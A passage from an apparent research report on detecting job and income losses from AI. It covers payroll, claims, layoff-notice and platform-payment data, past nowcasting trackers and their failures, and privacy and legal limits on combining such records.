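- AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. Across 22 broad occupation groups, the estimated slope is only 0.23, where 1 would be proportional. If the true relation is that flat, the two groups differ less in AI use than assumed, and the survey excludes even less.
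- Displaced workers don't move into the comparison group, which would make the measured gap larger than the loss.
- Employment in the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Removing the difference in their trends from 2015 to 2019 lowers the bound only to 0.38.
- The people in the time-use surveys resemble those in the employment data, and they report their saved time accurately.

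The difference between 0.39 and 0.36 is small, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results. The version that removes the 2015–19 trend excluded full conversion in an earlier run with 499 random resamples of the data, but not in a run with almost 2 million. Whether the bound falls just above or just below the threshold therefore matters little. Either way, the survey could barely detect the loss of all the time that AI saves.

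Results from other data are similar. A comparison based on a method by Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, has a bound of 0.45, against 0.35 for full conversion. Meng and Chen also used the annual survey of employers, which covers 686 occupations, but the standard error there would have to fall by 51 to 64 percent before the result could exclude full conversion. A larger sample might not achieve this, because much of the error probably comes from occupations growing at different rates for reasons specific to each occupation.

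Both household-survey comparisons pool all workers aged 18 to 64. Meng and Chen did not convert the payroll study's 19 percent shortfall for young workers to the same scale, because they could not match its occupations to theirs. They recommend that trackers publish how many hours workers in each occupation spend using AI, and the weights used in their employment comparisons, so that others can work out which effects a finding of no effect rules out.

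### Combining records

An analyst can check one record against another instead of waiting a month for a second reading. Suppose payouts from a marketplace and spending records from its clients each have a 5 percent error rate, and their errors are unrelated. Requiring both to show a loss in the same month then gives 3.2 true and 0.24 false alarms, the same as requiring a loss in two independent months of one record. The analyst still has to wait for the slower record to become available.

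The errors are unrelated only if they have different causes. A firm that leaves ADP distorts the payroll counts but not the wage reports that employers send to the states. A fee increase distorts marketplace payouts but not unemployment claims. A rise in interest rates could affect all four measures, so agreement among them would not show that AI was the cause.

It makes sense to base a warning on pairs of records that should both show the same loss, such as payroll counts and wage reports for young employees, or marketplace payouts and company spending for freelancers. Requiring every record to agree would miss most losses, because a hiring freeze appears in payroll counts but hardly in new benefit claims, and a copywriter's lost client appears in neither.

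Another approach is to combine several records into one index. McGuckin and Ozyildirim explain that composite indexes generally work better over time than their individual components because recessions have different causes. The leading index scales its components to have equal volatility. If claims typically change by 8 percent a month and payroll headcount by 0.4 percent, a simple sum of the changes would mostly reflect claims. Dividing each change by the standard deviation of that record's changes gives the two equal influence. However, small gains in the other records can still mask a collapse in one.

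The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Takeoff Tracker separately grades 12 national series for evidence of explosive economic growth from AI. In May 2026, seven series showed no evidence, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The same format would work for displacement. However, tracking many series separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If 12 independent indicators each had a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46 percent.

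Combining groups of workers can also reduce false alarms. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, compared a national Sahm rule with separate rules for each state. After the national alarm, state unemployment never fell over the next six months, and in about half the cases it rose by at least a percentage point. After a state's own alarm, unemployment often stayed flat or fell, partly because the first published state figures were inaccurate. The national rule still missed few of the steep rises. This may not carry over to AI, because a recession reaches most states, while AI could displace many translators and no nurses.

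### What the warning would trigger

A warning that leads to a few phone calls can afford to be wrong more often than one that leads to new benefits. If acting on a false alarm costs $F$, and failing to act on a true one costs $M$, acting is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that the alarm is true satisfies

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

Suppose a state agency could call 200 copywriters for $20,000, and would lose $180,000 by finding out about a real loss six months late. It should make the calls if the alarm has more than a 10 percent chance of being true. If a retraining program would waste $5 million when the alarm is false and save $5 million when it is true, the agency should start it only if that chance is above 50 percent. In the example of 100 occupations, a single month's alarm is true 46 percent of the time, which would justify the calls but not the program. An alarm that lasted two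 months would justify both if the errors in each month were independent.

*Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, likewise argues that indicators should meet the needs of the policymakers who use them, including their needs for the timing and stability of the signal. Analysts sometimes design rules to give no false alarms, but Employ America, a policy research group, points out that a recession is still possible when such rules give no warning. These rules may be useful for responding to a recession but are much less useful for preventing one.

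Under Sahm's proposal, the first payment, worth 0.7 percent of GDP in total, goes out after unemployment rises by half a percentage point. Payments in later years require a cumulative rise of at least 2 points. An AI warning could work the same way. The first threshold would trigger a cheap survey of an occupation, and its members would receive money only after a larger or longer fall in income.

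Acting early has a drawback even when the alarm is true. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated automatic extensions of unemployment benefits from 2001 to 2015. Adding an early trigger always meant that the average extra week of benefits was paid in a stronger labor market, where jobs were easier to find. But waiting for high unemployment would have left people without help for longer. The national rate did not reach 6.5 percent, a threshold for extended benefits, until October 2008, ten months into the recession.

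A program also needs a rule for when the alarm ends. If a state extends benefits by 26 weeks and unemployment drops back below the threshold after six weeks, the state could stop payments at once or let people already enrolled collect the remaining 20 weeks. Retraining for displaced copywriters would raise the same question, because payouts might recover for a few months while students were halfway through a course.

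## Earlier attempts to track the economy in real time

Economists were using fast private data long before they wanted to know about AI. They use it for *nowcasting*, which means estimating the current state of the economy from fast, partial data before official figures appear. Most hoped to detect recessions early or, in 2020, to measure the damage from the pandemic.

### The Federal Reserve's payroll index

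Before the Stanford researchers used ADP's records to study AI, economists at the Federal Reserve had turned them into a weekly count of private-sector jobs. Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources*, describe the method. They compare each client's headcount with its own headcount a week earlier, so a firm that joins or leaves ADP does not look like a change in jobs. They then weight the results to match the national mix of industries and business sizes:

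$$g = \sum_j s_j\, g_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the share of US jobs in group $j$, and $g_j$ is the growth in employment among ADP's clients in that group. Suppose hotels have 10 percent of the country's jobs but only 5 percent of the jobs at ADP's clients. If hotels cut their staff by 4 percent and other employers increase theirs by 0.1 percent, employment falls by 0.1 percent in the raw data and by 0.3 percent in the weighted data.

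Once a year the economists also reset the index to the near-complete count from employers' unemployment insurance filings, which BLS uses to correct its own payroll survey. To test the index, they compared its estimates before this correction with the final figures:

| | ADP index | BLS payroll survey |
|---|---|---|
| Years in which it was closer, 2008–17 | 4 | 6 |
| Typical yearly error, 2008–17 | 0.49% | 0.36% |
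| Average yearly error, 2008–10 | 200,000 jobs | 490,000 jobs |
| Jobs lost by August 2008 (final figure 1.4 million) | 1.0 million | 750,000 |

The index did better than the survey in the recession, probably in part because of how BLS handles new firms. The survey cannot include a business until it is about a year old, so BLS estimates the missing jobs from past patterns. When a recession starts, fewer businesses open than usual, so the estimate is too high.

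The index did worse in quieter years. From 2013 to 2017 it overestimated job growth every year, by about 610,000 jobs on average. The good result also comes from only one recession, and the economists designed the index years after it ended. They used saved copies of ADP's files, so they did not rely on revised data, but they could still choose their method with hindsight.

Using both sources worked better than using either alone. In *Tracking the Labor Market with "Big Data"* (2019), Cajner, Crane and colleagues combined the two series with a Kalman filter, a statistical method that treats each as a noisy reading of the same true figure. The filter gave them roughly equal weight. Without ADP's data, the confidence interval was about 20 percent wider.

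### Eighteen million jobs in seven weeks

The pandemic was the index's first live test. *Tracking Labor Market Developments during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Cajner, Crane and colleagues, 2020), drafted by 15 April 2020, estimated that 18 million paid jobs were lost between 15 February and 4 April, about 13 million of them in the second half of March. The newest official payroll figures then available covered the pay period that included 12 March, and BLS did not publish April's until early May, so the index was about three weeks ahead.

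Weekly unemployment claims also soared in March, but they totaled less than the index's estimate for the same two weeks. Claims leave out reduced hiring, some people never file, and state offices had a backlog.

The economists had two ways to count a job. *Paid* employees received a paycheck in the pay period, and *active* employees were on the employer's payroll system whether or not they were paid. Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2020), in *The US Labor Market during the Beginning of the Pandemic Recession*, compared both with the official survey:

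| Change in private jobs, 2020 (millions) | BLS survey | ADP, paid | ADP, active |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| April | −18.9 | −23.9 | −13.1 |
| May | +3.7 | +3.8 | +1.6 |
| June | +5.4 | +5.3 | +4.4 |

Before the pandemic, the economists preferred the active count because it was steadier and better at predicting the official figures. In April 2020 it missed nearly a third of the job losses because it included workers on unpaid leave, while the paid count overstated the losses by about a quarter. A freelance marketplace faces the same choice. A copywriter who has had no contracts since March is still a registered user, so a count of accounts would not change when her income stopped.

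The first estimate for each week was the least reliable. ADP's clients pay on different schedules, and the first figures covered only those that pay weekly and about half of those that pay every two weeks, which together employ roughly half the workers. The economists estimated the rest from the usual relation between first and final figures, but this was less accurate in spring 2020 than at any time since 2005. The first estimates generally understated the losses, though revisions after the second estimate were small.

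Average pay rose by more than 6 percent between February and April. More than 35 percent of workers in the lowest-paid fifth had lost their jobs, at least temporarily, compared with 9 percent in the highest-paid fifth, so the people still at work were better paid on average. When economists followed individual workers, they found that base pay was flat and that nearly 7 million people who kept their jobs had taken a pay cut.

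### How the Federal Reserve lost the data

Federal Reserve governor Waller (2025) cited the index in a footnote to his August 2025 speech, *Let's get on with it*. He wrote that preliminary ADP figures showed continued deterioration in the weeks after the last jobs report's reference period. ADP stopped supplying the data after the speech, according to Bloomberg's *Fed's Loss of ADP Labor Statistics Adds to Data Vacuum* (2025).

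ADP did not explain its decision. Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* (2025) suggested that someone at the company feared for its client relationships. The news came out during the October 2025 government shutdown, and the Federal Reserve lacked both ADP's weekly payroll data and the household survey that month.

A few days later ADP began publishing its own weekly estimate, as Axios reported in *New weekly ADP indicator shows rebound in employment* (2025). On 22 September 2026, ADP (2026) reported that private employers had added an average of 20,000 jobs a week over the four weeks to 5 September. The lag of 17 days is short, but the estimate is a single national figure, while the Federal Reserve's economists had been able to divide the records by industry, place and size of business.

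### Spending and jobs on one map

*The Economic Impacts of COVID-19* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2020) combined anonymized records from companies such as card processors and payroll firms to track spending, business revenue and employment by county, industry and income group. Opportunity Insights, a research group based at Harvard, published the figures on a public website during the pandemic. Official county job counts come from unemployment insurance filings and take about two quarters to appear, so the project's local figures were available several months earlier.

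Because the records covered both customers and workers, the researchers could trace how customers' spending cuts affected workers. High-income households cut their spending sharply in mid-March 2020, mostly on services that require personal contact. Small businesses in rich, dense neighborhoods lost revenue, and their low-paid employees lost work. Payroll records alone would have shown the job losses but not that customers had stopped coming. For AI, the nearest equivalent is Ramp's data, which show a company's AI subscriptions and its freelance spending together.

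The accuracy of Chetty, Friedman and Stepner's data is harder to judge than that of the Federal Reserve's index. They could compare their national series with official statistics, but hardly any official figures existed for a single county in a single week. They released the data without waiting for a journal, and the final paper, *The Economic Impacts of COVID-19* (2023), appeared just over three years after the first lockdowns.

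### Notices of layoffs still to come

Layoff notices are unusual because employers file them before anyone loses a job. Under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, larger employers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. No federal office collects the notices, so Krolikowski and Lunsford (2024) gathered them state by state for *Advance layoff notices and aggregate job loss*. They found that the number of workers affected by notices changes before initial unemployment claims, the unemployment rate and private employment do.

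*Advance Layoff Notices and Labor Market Forecasting* (Krolikowski and Lunsford, 2020), the paper's first version, found the strongest effects one and two months ahead, as a 60-day notice rule would suggest. A national index built from the layoff notices also substantially improved real-time forecasts of manufacturing employment.

The notices miss most smaller cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* lists three events that require one:

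- a plant closing that costs at least 50 jobs
- a layoff of at least 50 people who make up at least 33 percent of the staff at the site
- a layoff of at least 500 people at one site

An employer with 1,000 people at one site could therefore lay off 329 of them without notice. Several layoffs within 90 days can count as one, but a firm that dismisses 40 people every four months never reaches the threshold. A firm that stops hiring doesn't reach it either, and that is how most of the young workers' jobs in the payroll study disappeared.

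Employers may give shorter notice when they could not have foreseen the cause of the layoffs. The lead time is therefore likely to be shorter in a sudden crisis and longest when a company plans its cuts months ahead, for instance to replace a call center with chatbots.

### Platform income in bank accounts

Gig workers and freelancers appear in neither payrolls nor layoff notices, but bank records show what they receive. For *The Online Platform Economy in 2018* (2018), the JPMorgan Chase Institute searched 39 million anonymized checking accounts for payments from 128 online platforms. It found 38 million payments to 2.3 million accounts between October 2012 and March 2018. The report came out in September 2018, six months after the last payments it covered, whereas tax data take one to two years to become available.

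GeekWire reported that average monthly platform earnings of drivers and couriers fell by 53 percent between 2013 and 2017. This drop is not clear evidence of a collapse in drivers' incomes, because the JPMorgan Chase Institute later estimated that at least 45 percent of the decline in monthly driver revenue came from people driving less often within the month.

Suppose 100 drivers each earn $400 a week and work every week, or $1,600 a month. If another 100 people sign up and drive one week a month for the same $400, average monthly earnings fall to $1,000, although the original drivers earn as much as before. In tax records, Abraham and colleagues also found much smaller losses among established drivers with higher earnings.

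Like a tax return, a bank account combines income from several sources, so it would show a translator's shrinking marketplace payouts alongside the wages from a new job. Payments from private clients are harder to classify, because a bank transfer from a publisher does not show what it was for. The Gig Economy Data Hub notes that Chase's customers do not fully represent the country and that the analyzed records end in June 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

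### Two trackers that stopped working

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, one to two weeks before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its figures. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the Flu Trends estimate was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Flu Trends had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011.

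Google Flu Trends went wrong partly because Google chose its search terms from about 50 million candidates by how well they matched only 1,152 past readings. If one unrelated term in 10,000 matched by chance, there would be 5,000 such terms. Some of the terms that fit the flu season were about winter activities. Lazer and colleagues use the term *big data hubris* for the underlying assumption that a huge dataset can replace traditional data instead of adding to it.

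Google also kept changing its search engine. It began suggesting related searches and offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which probably led healthy people to search for more flu-related terms. Flu Trends counted those searches as illness. Payment records have the same weakness, since a marketplace can raise its fee or a streaming service can change its fraud filter.

Both faults would have caused smaller errors if Google had corrected its estimates as new CDC reports came in. If Flu Trends was 40 percent too high two weeks ago, it is probably still too high now, and dividing by 1.4 removes most of the error. Lazer and colleagues found that combining Flu Trends with the CDC's older figures, and recalibrating as new ones arrived, was more accurate than using either source alone. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

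The other failure was a job loss index built from Twitter. In *Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows*, Antenucci, Cafarella and colleagues (2014) counted tweets with phrases such as "lost my job" and combined the counts into a weekly index. The index followed initial unemployment claims and predicted 15 to 20 percent of the variance in forecasters' errors. This gain is modest, since removing 20 percent of the variance would cut a typical miss of 10,000 claims to about 8,900.

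The Twitter index later stopped tracking unemployment claims, and the reason remains unclear. The researchers had only about two years of tweets, none from a recession. Who uses Twitter and what they use it for also change quickly, so the same number of job losses could produce more tweets in one year than in another. Official claims figures come out every week, so the breakdown was easy to notice.

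Tweets may still be useful in a crisis. *Measuring Job Loss during the Pandemic Recession in Real Time with Twitter Data*, a 2023 Federal Reserve paper, used them to track job loss in 2020, when unemployment claims were an imperfect guide.

### Telephone operators

All of these trackers date from the past 20 years. The best evidence on slower losses caused by a new technology comes from researchers who reconstructed those losses long afterward.

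In the early twentieth century, connecting telephone calls by hand was among the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced these operators with mechanical switches in more than half of its network. Each city changed over on a particular date, and Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that changed over at different times.

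The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent after a city's changeover and never recovered. Young women's overall employment did not fall, because clerical and service jobs grew enough to make up for the lost operator jobs. But ten years later, women who were operators at the time of the changeover were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work.

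This would have been hard to see at the time. An official watching young women's employment rate would have found nothing wrong. A national count of operators would have hidden the local drops, because cities changed over in different years. If cities with a tenth of all operators changed over in one year and lost two-thirds of their operators, the national total would fall by less than 7 percent, and growing telephone use elsewhere could hide even that.

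AT&T's payroll would have shown the drop in each city within weeks, but not what happened to the women who left. Most states had no unemployment insurance until the second half of the 1930s, so there were no claims or wage reports to follow. Feigenbaum and Gross traced the women by linking their census records with the help of genealogy data. The government keeps individual census records closed for 72 years, so nobody outside it could have done this with the 1940 census before 2012.

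Exposure would have been a poor guide to when telephone operators' work was automated. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) notes that mechanical switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T began to automate only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. A score based on what machines could do would have ranked operators near the top 30 years too early.

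### Patents and the people already in the job

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues studied many technologies at once in *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023). They used the text of patents and job descriptions to measure how exposed each kind of worker was to new inventions, and linked this measure to individual workers' earnings. The measure varies by occupation and industry, and over time.

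Their most useful result for a warning system is that technologies that help workers instead of replacing them still lowered the earnings of people already in the job. These technologies raised the total wages paid to the affected groups, mostly by increasing employment, and new entrants earned more. The losses fell mainly on white-collar, older and higher-paid workers, whose skills suited the older way of working.

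Suppose an occupation has 1,000 members who earn $60,000 each. A new technology arrives, 200 people leave, the remaining 800 drop to $54,000, and 400 newcomers start at $66,000:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 1,000 | 1,200 | +20% |
| Total wages | $60.0 million | $69.6 million | +16% |
| Average pay | $60,000 | $58,000 | −3% |
| Pay of those who stayed | $60,000 | $54,000 | −10% |

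Headcount and total pay both suggest a boom, but only records that follow the same people over time show the 10 percent loss. Patents are public, so someone could have calculated the exposure early, but the individual earnings records would have taken much longer to reach researchers.

The pattern for AI has so far been nearly the reverse, since young workers in exposed jobs lost ground and those aged 35 to 49 did not. A monitor that follows only 22- to 25-year-olds could therefore miss a later stage in which experienced workers' pay falls. A count of jobs would also have missed most of the income lost by telephone operators and the workers in the patent study.

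### Sudden shocks and slow shifts

A tracker that works in a crisis can miss a gradual change, because the change may be smaller than the tracker's ordinary errors. Paid private employment fell by 20.6 percent in about ten weeks in spring 2020, about 42 times the payroll index's typical error for a whole year. Even a crude measure would have detected that. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the fall in young workers' exposed jobs came to about 0.5 percent of all jobs in the payroll dashboard's sample, which is roughly the index's typical error for a single year.

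Getting data three weeks earlier was valuable in April 2020, when Congress was deciding how much to spend on relief. It matters much less for a loss that grows by about a hundredth of a percentage point a month, where a good comparison group is more useful.

The baseline is also harder to choose. In 2020 economists could compare each week with mid-February, and only the pandemic could plausibly have removed a fifth of paid jobs by late April. With AI, the comparison covers three and a half years, long enough for interest rates, remote work and the end of a hiring boom to have affected jobs too.

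When the economy changes slowly, errors in a measure also have time to build up. The Federal Reserve's index overestimated job growth for five years in a row, and the yearly correction caught the error each time. That correction relies on insurance filings, which mostly do not list workers' occupations, so it cannot fix a count of 24-year-old copywriters. The American Community Survey can be used to correct such a count, but only much later.

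Whether a change is gradual or abrupt depends partly on where one looks, however. The replacement of telephone operators took decades nationally but was abrupt in each city, so a researcher who knew the changeover dates could compare the months before and after. Some effects of AI may be similarly abrupt, such as the fall in freelance job posts within months of ChatGPT's release. For a single company, the closest equivalent to a changeover date is the date of its first invoice for AI services.

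### What the successes had in common

The most reliable measures came from records of the event being tracked. An employer issues a paycheck because someone works there, and files a layoff notice because it plans to dismiss people. Someone may search for "fever", however, only because they have just read a news story about flu. This supports using payment records to detect lost income, provided the analyst knows when fees, thresholds and definitions change.

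The successful trackers also followed the same firms or places over time and could be corrected against slower official data. Cajner and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Blended Data*, argue that the success of private data during the pandemic showed how valuable traditional statistics are for checking such data. Current trackers of AI's effects are harder to check this way because no complete official count exists for the groups they compare, such as young workers in exposed occupations.

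Finally, real-time tracking depends on a continued supply of data. ADP could end the Federal Reserve's access without giving a reason, and Google could close Flu Trends. The supply of layoff notices is more secure because employers must file them.

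## Privacy law and access to the records

Suppose an economist wants to find out what happened to copywriters who lost marketplace work in 2026. The marketplace knows what it paid them, state unemployment agencies know their wages from any later jobs, and the IRS knows their total income. The economist can't simply combine the three sets of records, because different rules cover each set.

### Who may use which records

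| Holder | Records | Who may use them, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| IRS | Tax returns and 1099 forms | IRS staff, to run the tax system; a few listed agencies, for statistics and other set purposes |
| Census Bureau | Surveys and states' wage reports | Its staff and specially sworn researchers, for statistics only |
| State unemployment agencies | Benefit claims and wage reports | The agency, other public officials who need them for their duties, and those officials' contractors |
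| British government bodies | Tax, benefit and survey records without names | Accredited researchers, for approved projects |
| Companies in the EU | Payrolls and payouts | The company, for the original purpose or for research with safeguards |
| ADP and US marketplaces | Payrolls and payouts | Mostly whomever the company admits by contract |

Section 6103 of the US tax code, enacted after the Watergate scandal, makes tax returns confidential unless a listed exception applies. One exception lets the Census Bureau use some tax records for statistics, but it does not cover the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the unemployment rate. The bureau therefore cannot check freelancers' incomes against their 1099 forms. University economists usually need a research agreement with the IRS, on a subject that helps it run the tax system. A study of unreported self-employment income meets that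 condition more easily than a study of translators who lost clients to AI.

Title 13, the law that governs the Census Bureau, allows its data to be used only for statistical purposes, and an employee who discloses someone's answers can go to prison for up to five years. Outside researchers can take the same oath as employees and work with the data at a federal research data center. Their project must benefit the Bureau's programs, and approval often takes months. Some states also require their own approval before anyone uses their wage reports.

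Federal rules require states to keep unemployment records confidential. The rules allow states to share the records with other officials and their contractors, but do not require it. A national version of California's claims tracker would therefore need each state to agree to share its records.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally stops a company from collecting personal data for one purpose and using it for an incompatible one. It treats research and statistics as compatible if the company takes precautions, such as replacing names with codes. A German payroll firm could in principle study its clients' records for signs of displacement, but the GDPR does not oblige it to let anyone else do so. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, by contrast, lets the Office for National Statistics require larger companies to supply data for official statistics. A statistical office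 with that power could keep a tracker running even if a payroll company wanted to stop supplying data, as ADP did with the Federal Reserve.

Freelancers can also release their own records. The GDPR entitles a French copywriter to a copy of the data a marketplace holds on her, which she can pass to researchers. An American can authorize the IRS to send her tax return to someone she names. But people who have lost work may be more likely to volunteer their records, which would make the losses look larger than they are.

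### The ADP and California agreements

Brynjolfsson and colleagues study ADP's payrolls under a data-use agreement. They can publish results by occupation and share their code, but they can't share the records, so other economists can check the method but can't rerun it on the same data. ADP may review the paper to prevent disclosure of confidential information. It also supports the Stanford lab financially, as a corporate affiliate and through an unrelated research project. Nothing suggests that ADP has changed a finding, though an outsider would find it hard to tell.

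The more serious restriction for research on AI is that ADP replaces each firm's identity with a code, so the researchers cannot match payrolls to evidence of AI adoption, such as job ads or remarks to investors.

ADP and a company that sells AI subscriptions could link their customer records without revealing firms' names. Each would use the same secret key to turn its customers' nine-digit employer identification numbers into codes. A third party would match the codes and give researchers a file showing, for example, that firm 4817 bought AI in March 2025. The key has to stay secret because there are only a billion nine-digit numbers, and anyone who had it could compute the code for every one. Researchers might still recognize an unusual firm, such as the only insurer in its state with 40,000 employees, so ADP would have reason to insist that they use the data in a secure room, or to refuse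 to share it.

California's arrangement is more restrictive for researchers, but anyone can download the resulting counts. California Policy Lab works from tabulations of the state's unemployment records, under an agreement that sets the permitted uses. If a researcher wants a breakdown that the state has not tabulated, state staff have to produce it. State confidentiality rules also require the tracker to withhold counts based on very few claims.

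### Suppression and secure rooms

*Small-cell suppression* means withholding figures for groups so small that readers could identify individuals. Deleting the small figure is often not enough. Suppose a county had these claims from workers in highly exposed occupations:

| Age | Claims |
|---|---|
| 26–35 | 22 |
| 36–45 | 19 |
| 46–55 | 14 |
| 56–65 | 3 |
| Total | 58 |

If the state withheld only the 3, anyone could work it out by subtracting the other groups' figures from the total of 58. The state also has to withhold a second figure, perhaps the 14, so that readers learn only that the two groups add up to 17.

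Suppression can also hide the start of a rise in claims. If a state withholds counts below 11, claims from translators in one county could increase from 4 to 10 a month without any published figure changing.

A secure research room lets approved researchers work with exact figures. Staff check every table before it leaves, so researchers cannot publish a count as small as three people. A tracker could run its calculations inside the room and release only whether an occupation had passed a warning threshold, which reveals much less than the figures do. The checks would have to be quick, or the delay would cancel the benefit of detecting losses early.

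### Adding noise to a monthly total

An agency can publish figures for small groups if it adds random noise to them. *Differential privacy* is a way of choosing the noise so that no published figure depends much on any one person.

Suppose a marketplace wants to publish the total monthly income of its copywriters in one city. It first caps each person's income at $10,000, so adding or removing one person changes the total by at most $10,000. It then adds a random amount from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The standard deviation of the noise depends on the cap $\Delta$ and a privacy parameter $\varepsilon$:

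$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\Delta}{\varepsilon} = \frac{\sqrt{2} \times \$10{,}000}{1} \approx \$14{,}100$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, including any one person in the data makes a given published result at most about 2.7 times more or less likely. A smaller $\varepsilon$ protects people better but needs more noise.

The amount of noise is the same for any number of people, so it matters far more for a small group:

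| | 40 copywriters | 4,000 copywriters |
|---|---|---|
| Total income at $3,000 each | $120,000 | $12,000,000 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | $14,100 | $14,100 |
| Noise as a share of the total | 12% | 0.12% |
| Fall that stands out from the noise | 27% | 0.27% |

The last row compares two months, each with its own noise. It gives the size of fall that noise alone would match or exceed in only 5 percent of comparisons. If 10 of the 40 copywriters lost all their income, the total would fall by 25 percent, but the published figures could not reliably show that fall.

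Early effects are most likely to show in groups as small as 40. The first losses to AI tend to affect one kind of work, such as product descriptions or stock illustrations, and they disappear in an average for all freelancers. Pooling 100 cities would solve the noise problem but hide a loss confined to one of them.

Publishing every month makes the problem worse, because each release reveals more about the same people. Twelve monthly totals with $\varepsilon = 1$ have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 12, which guarantees very little privacy. To keep the whole year at 1, the marketplace would have to use $\varepsilon = 1/12$ for each month. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about $170,000, more than the 40 copywriters earn together.

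Lowering the cap to $5,000 halves the noise but hides losses among the best paid, since someone whose income fell from $9,000 to $5,000 a month would show no change.

The Census Bureau has used a different method for the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. It multiplies each employer's figures by a random factor that stays the same over time. If an employer's factor is 1.08 and its staff falls from 100 to 90, the distorted figures are 108 and 97.2, still a fall of 10 percent. This method suits a warning system much better because it preserves the trend. The protection is weaker, however, because anyone who learns one true figure for an employer can work out the factor and recover the other true figures.

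### Tax records and immigration enforcement

People give information to the IRS so that it can calculate their tax. In 2025 the IRS agreed to use its records to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) locate people. ICE asked about 1.28 million individuals, and the IRS verified 47,289, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*. For fewer than 5 percent of those, the IRS mistakenly added address details that ICE did not have.

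Section 6103 allows some disclosures for nontax criminal investigations. CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* explains that the requesting agency must first supply the person's name and address, so that it cannot search the tax files for people it has not identified. Federal district judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by not checking that ICE had supplied an address. She noted that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" and still received an address, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*.

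In February 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington declined in a separate case to block the agreement itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*. Under the opinion quoted in The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*, addresses do not get the special protection that the law gives other taxpayer information. But in September the same court kept the block on the procedure the IRS had used to answer ICE's requests, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

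A second order blocking IRS-ICE data sharing, from a federal judge in Massachusetts, is under appeal. At an October hearing, the appeals judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law would let it target nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

This dispute is about addresses, but it could also distort the income records. The groups that sued in Massachusetts argued that sharing the data discourages immigrants from filing, according to Thomson Reuters' *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. If 50 of a city's 1,000 self-employed translators stopped filing, tax data would show the occupation shrinking by 5 percent even if none of them had lost a client.

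A system that tracks income losses from AI could also be used to check benefit claims. If a state linked marketplace payouts to those claims, it could see which copywriters had lost income, but also which had worked while collecting benefits. States already compare wage reports with claims to find such cases, so freelancers would have some reason to object to the link.

A law that allows only statistical uses would meet that objection, but it would also limit what a warning could achieve. The Census Bureau could publish that copywriters in Ohio were losing income, but could not give the state their names so that it could offer them retraining. The state would have to advertise the help to everyone, or contact people through its own records, such as its list of benefit claimants.

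### Making employers report AI job losses

Wider access would not solve the problem that payment records omit the reason for a loss. Several governments have therefore decided to ask employers, or are considering it. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and work in Congress in the year to 15 March 2026 alone. These are the main reporting rules and proposals:

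| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What employers would report |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | In force since 2025 | Whether layoffs are related to AI |
| Connecticut layoff notices | In force since October 2026 | Whether layoffs are related to AI or other technology |
| California's SB 951 | Signed 30 September 2026 | Occupations, locations, tasks and type of AI |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed, awaiting the governor's decision | Estimated jobs and hours lost or gained, once a year |
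| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Before the US Senate | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Hawley-Warner) | Before the US Congress | Layoffs, hires and unfilled posts linked to AI, every quarter |

New York's experience is discouraging. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no employer there has cited AI in a layoff notice since the rule changed. In the first 11 months of 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 announced US job cuts that employers attributed to AI, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. New York has about 6 percent of US jobs, so its proportional share would be roughly 8,500 cuts. The actual share may differ, and some cuts are too small to require a notice, but zero is still hard to explain. Companies may be more willing to mention AI to investors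 than on a government form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blames the lack of clear guidance on what counts.

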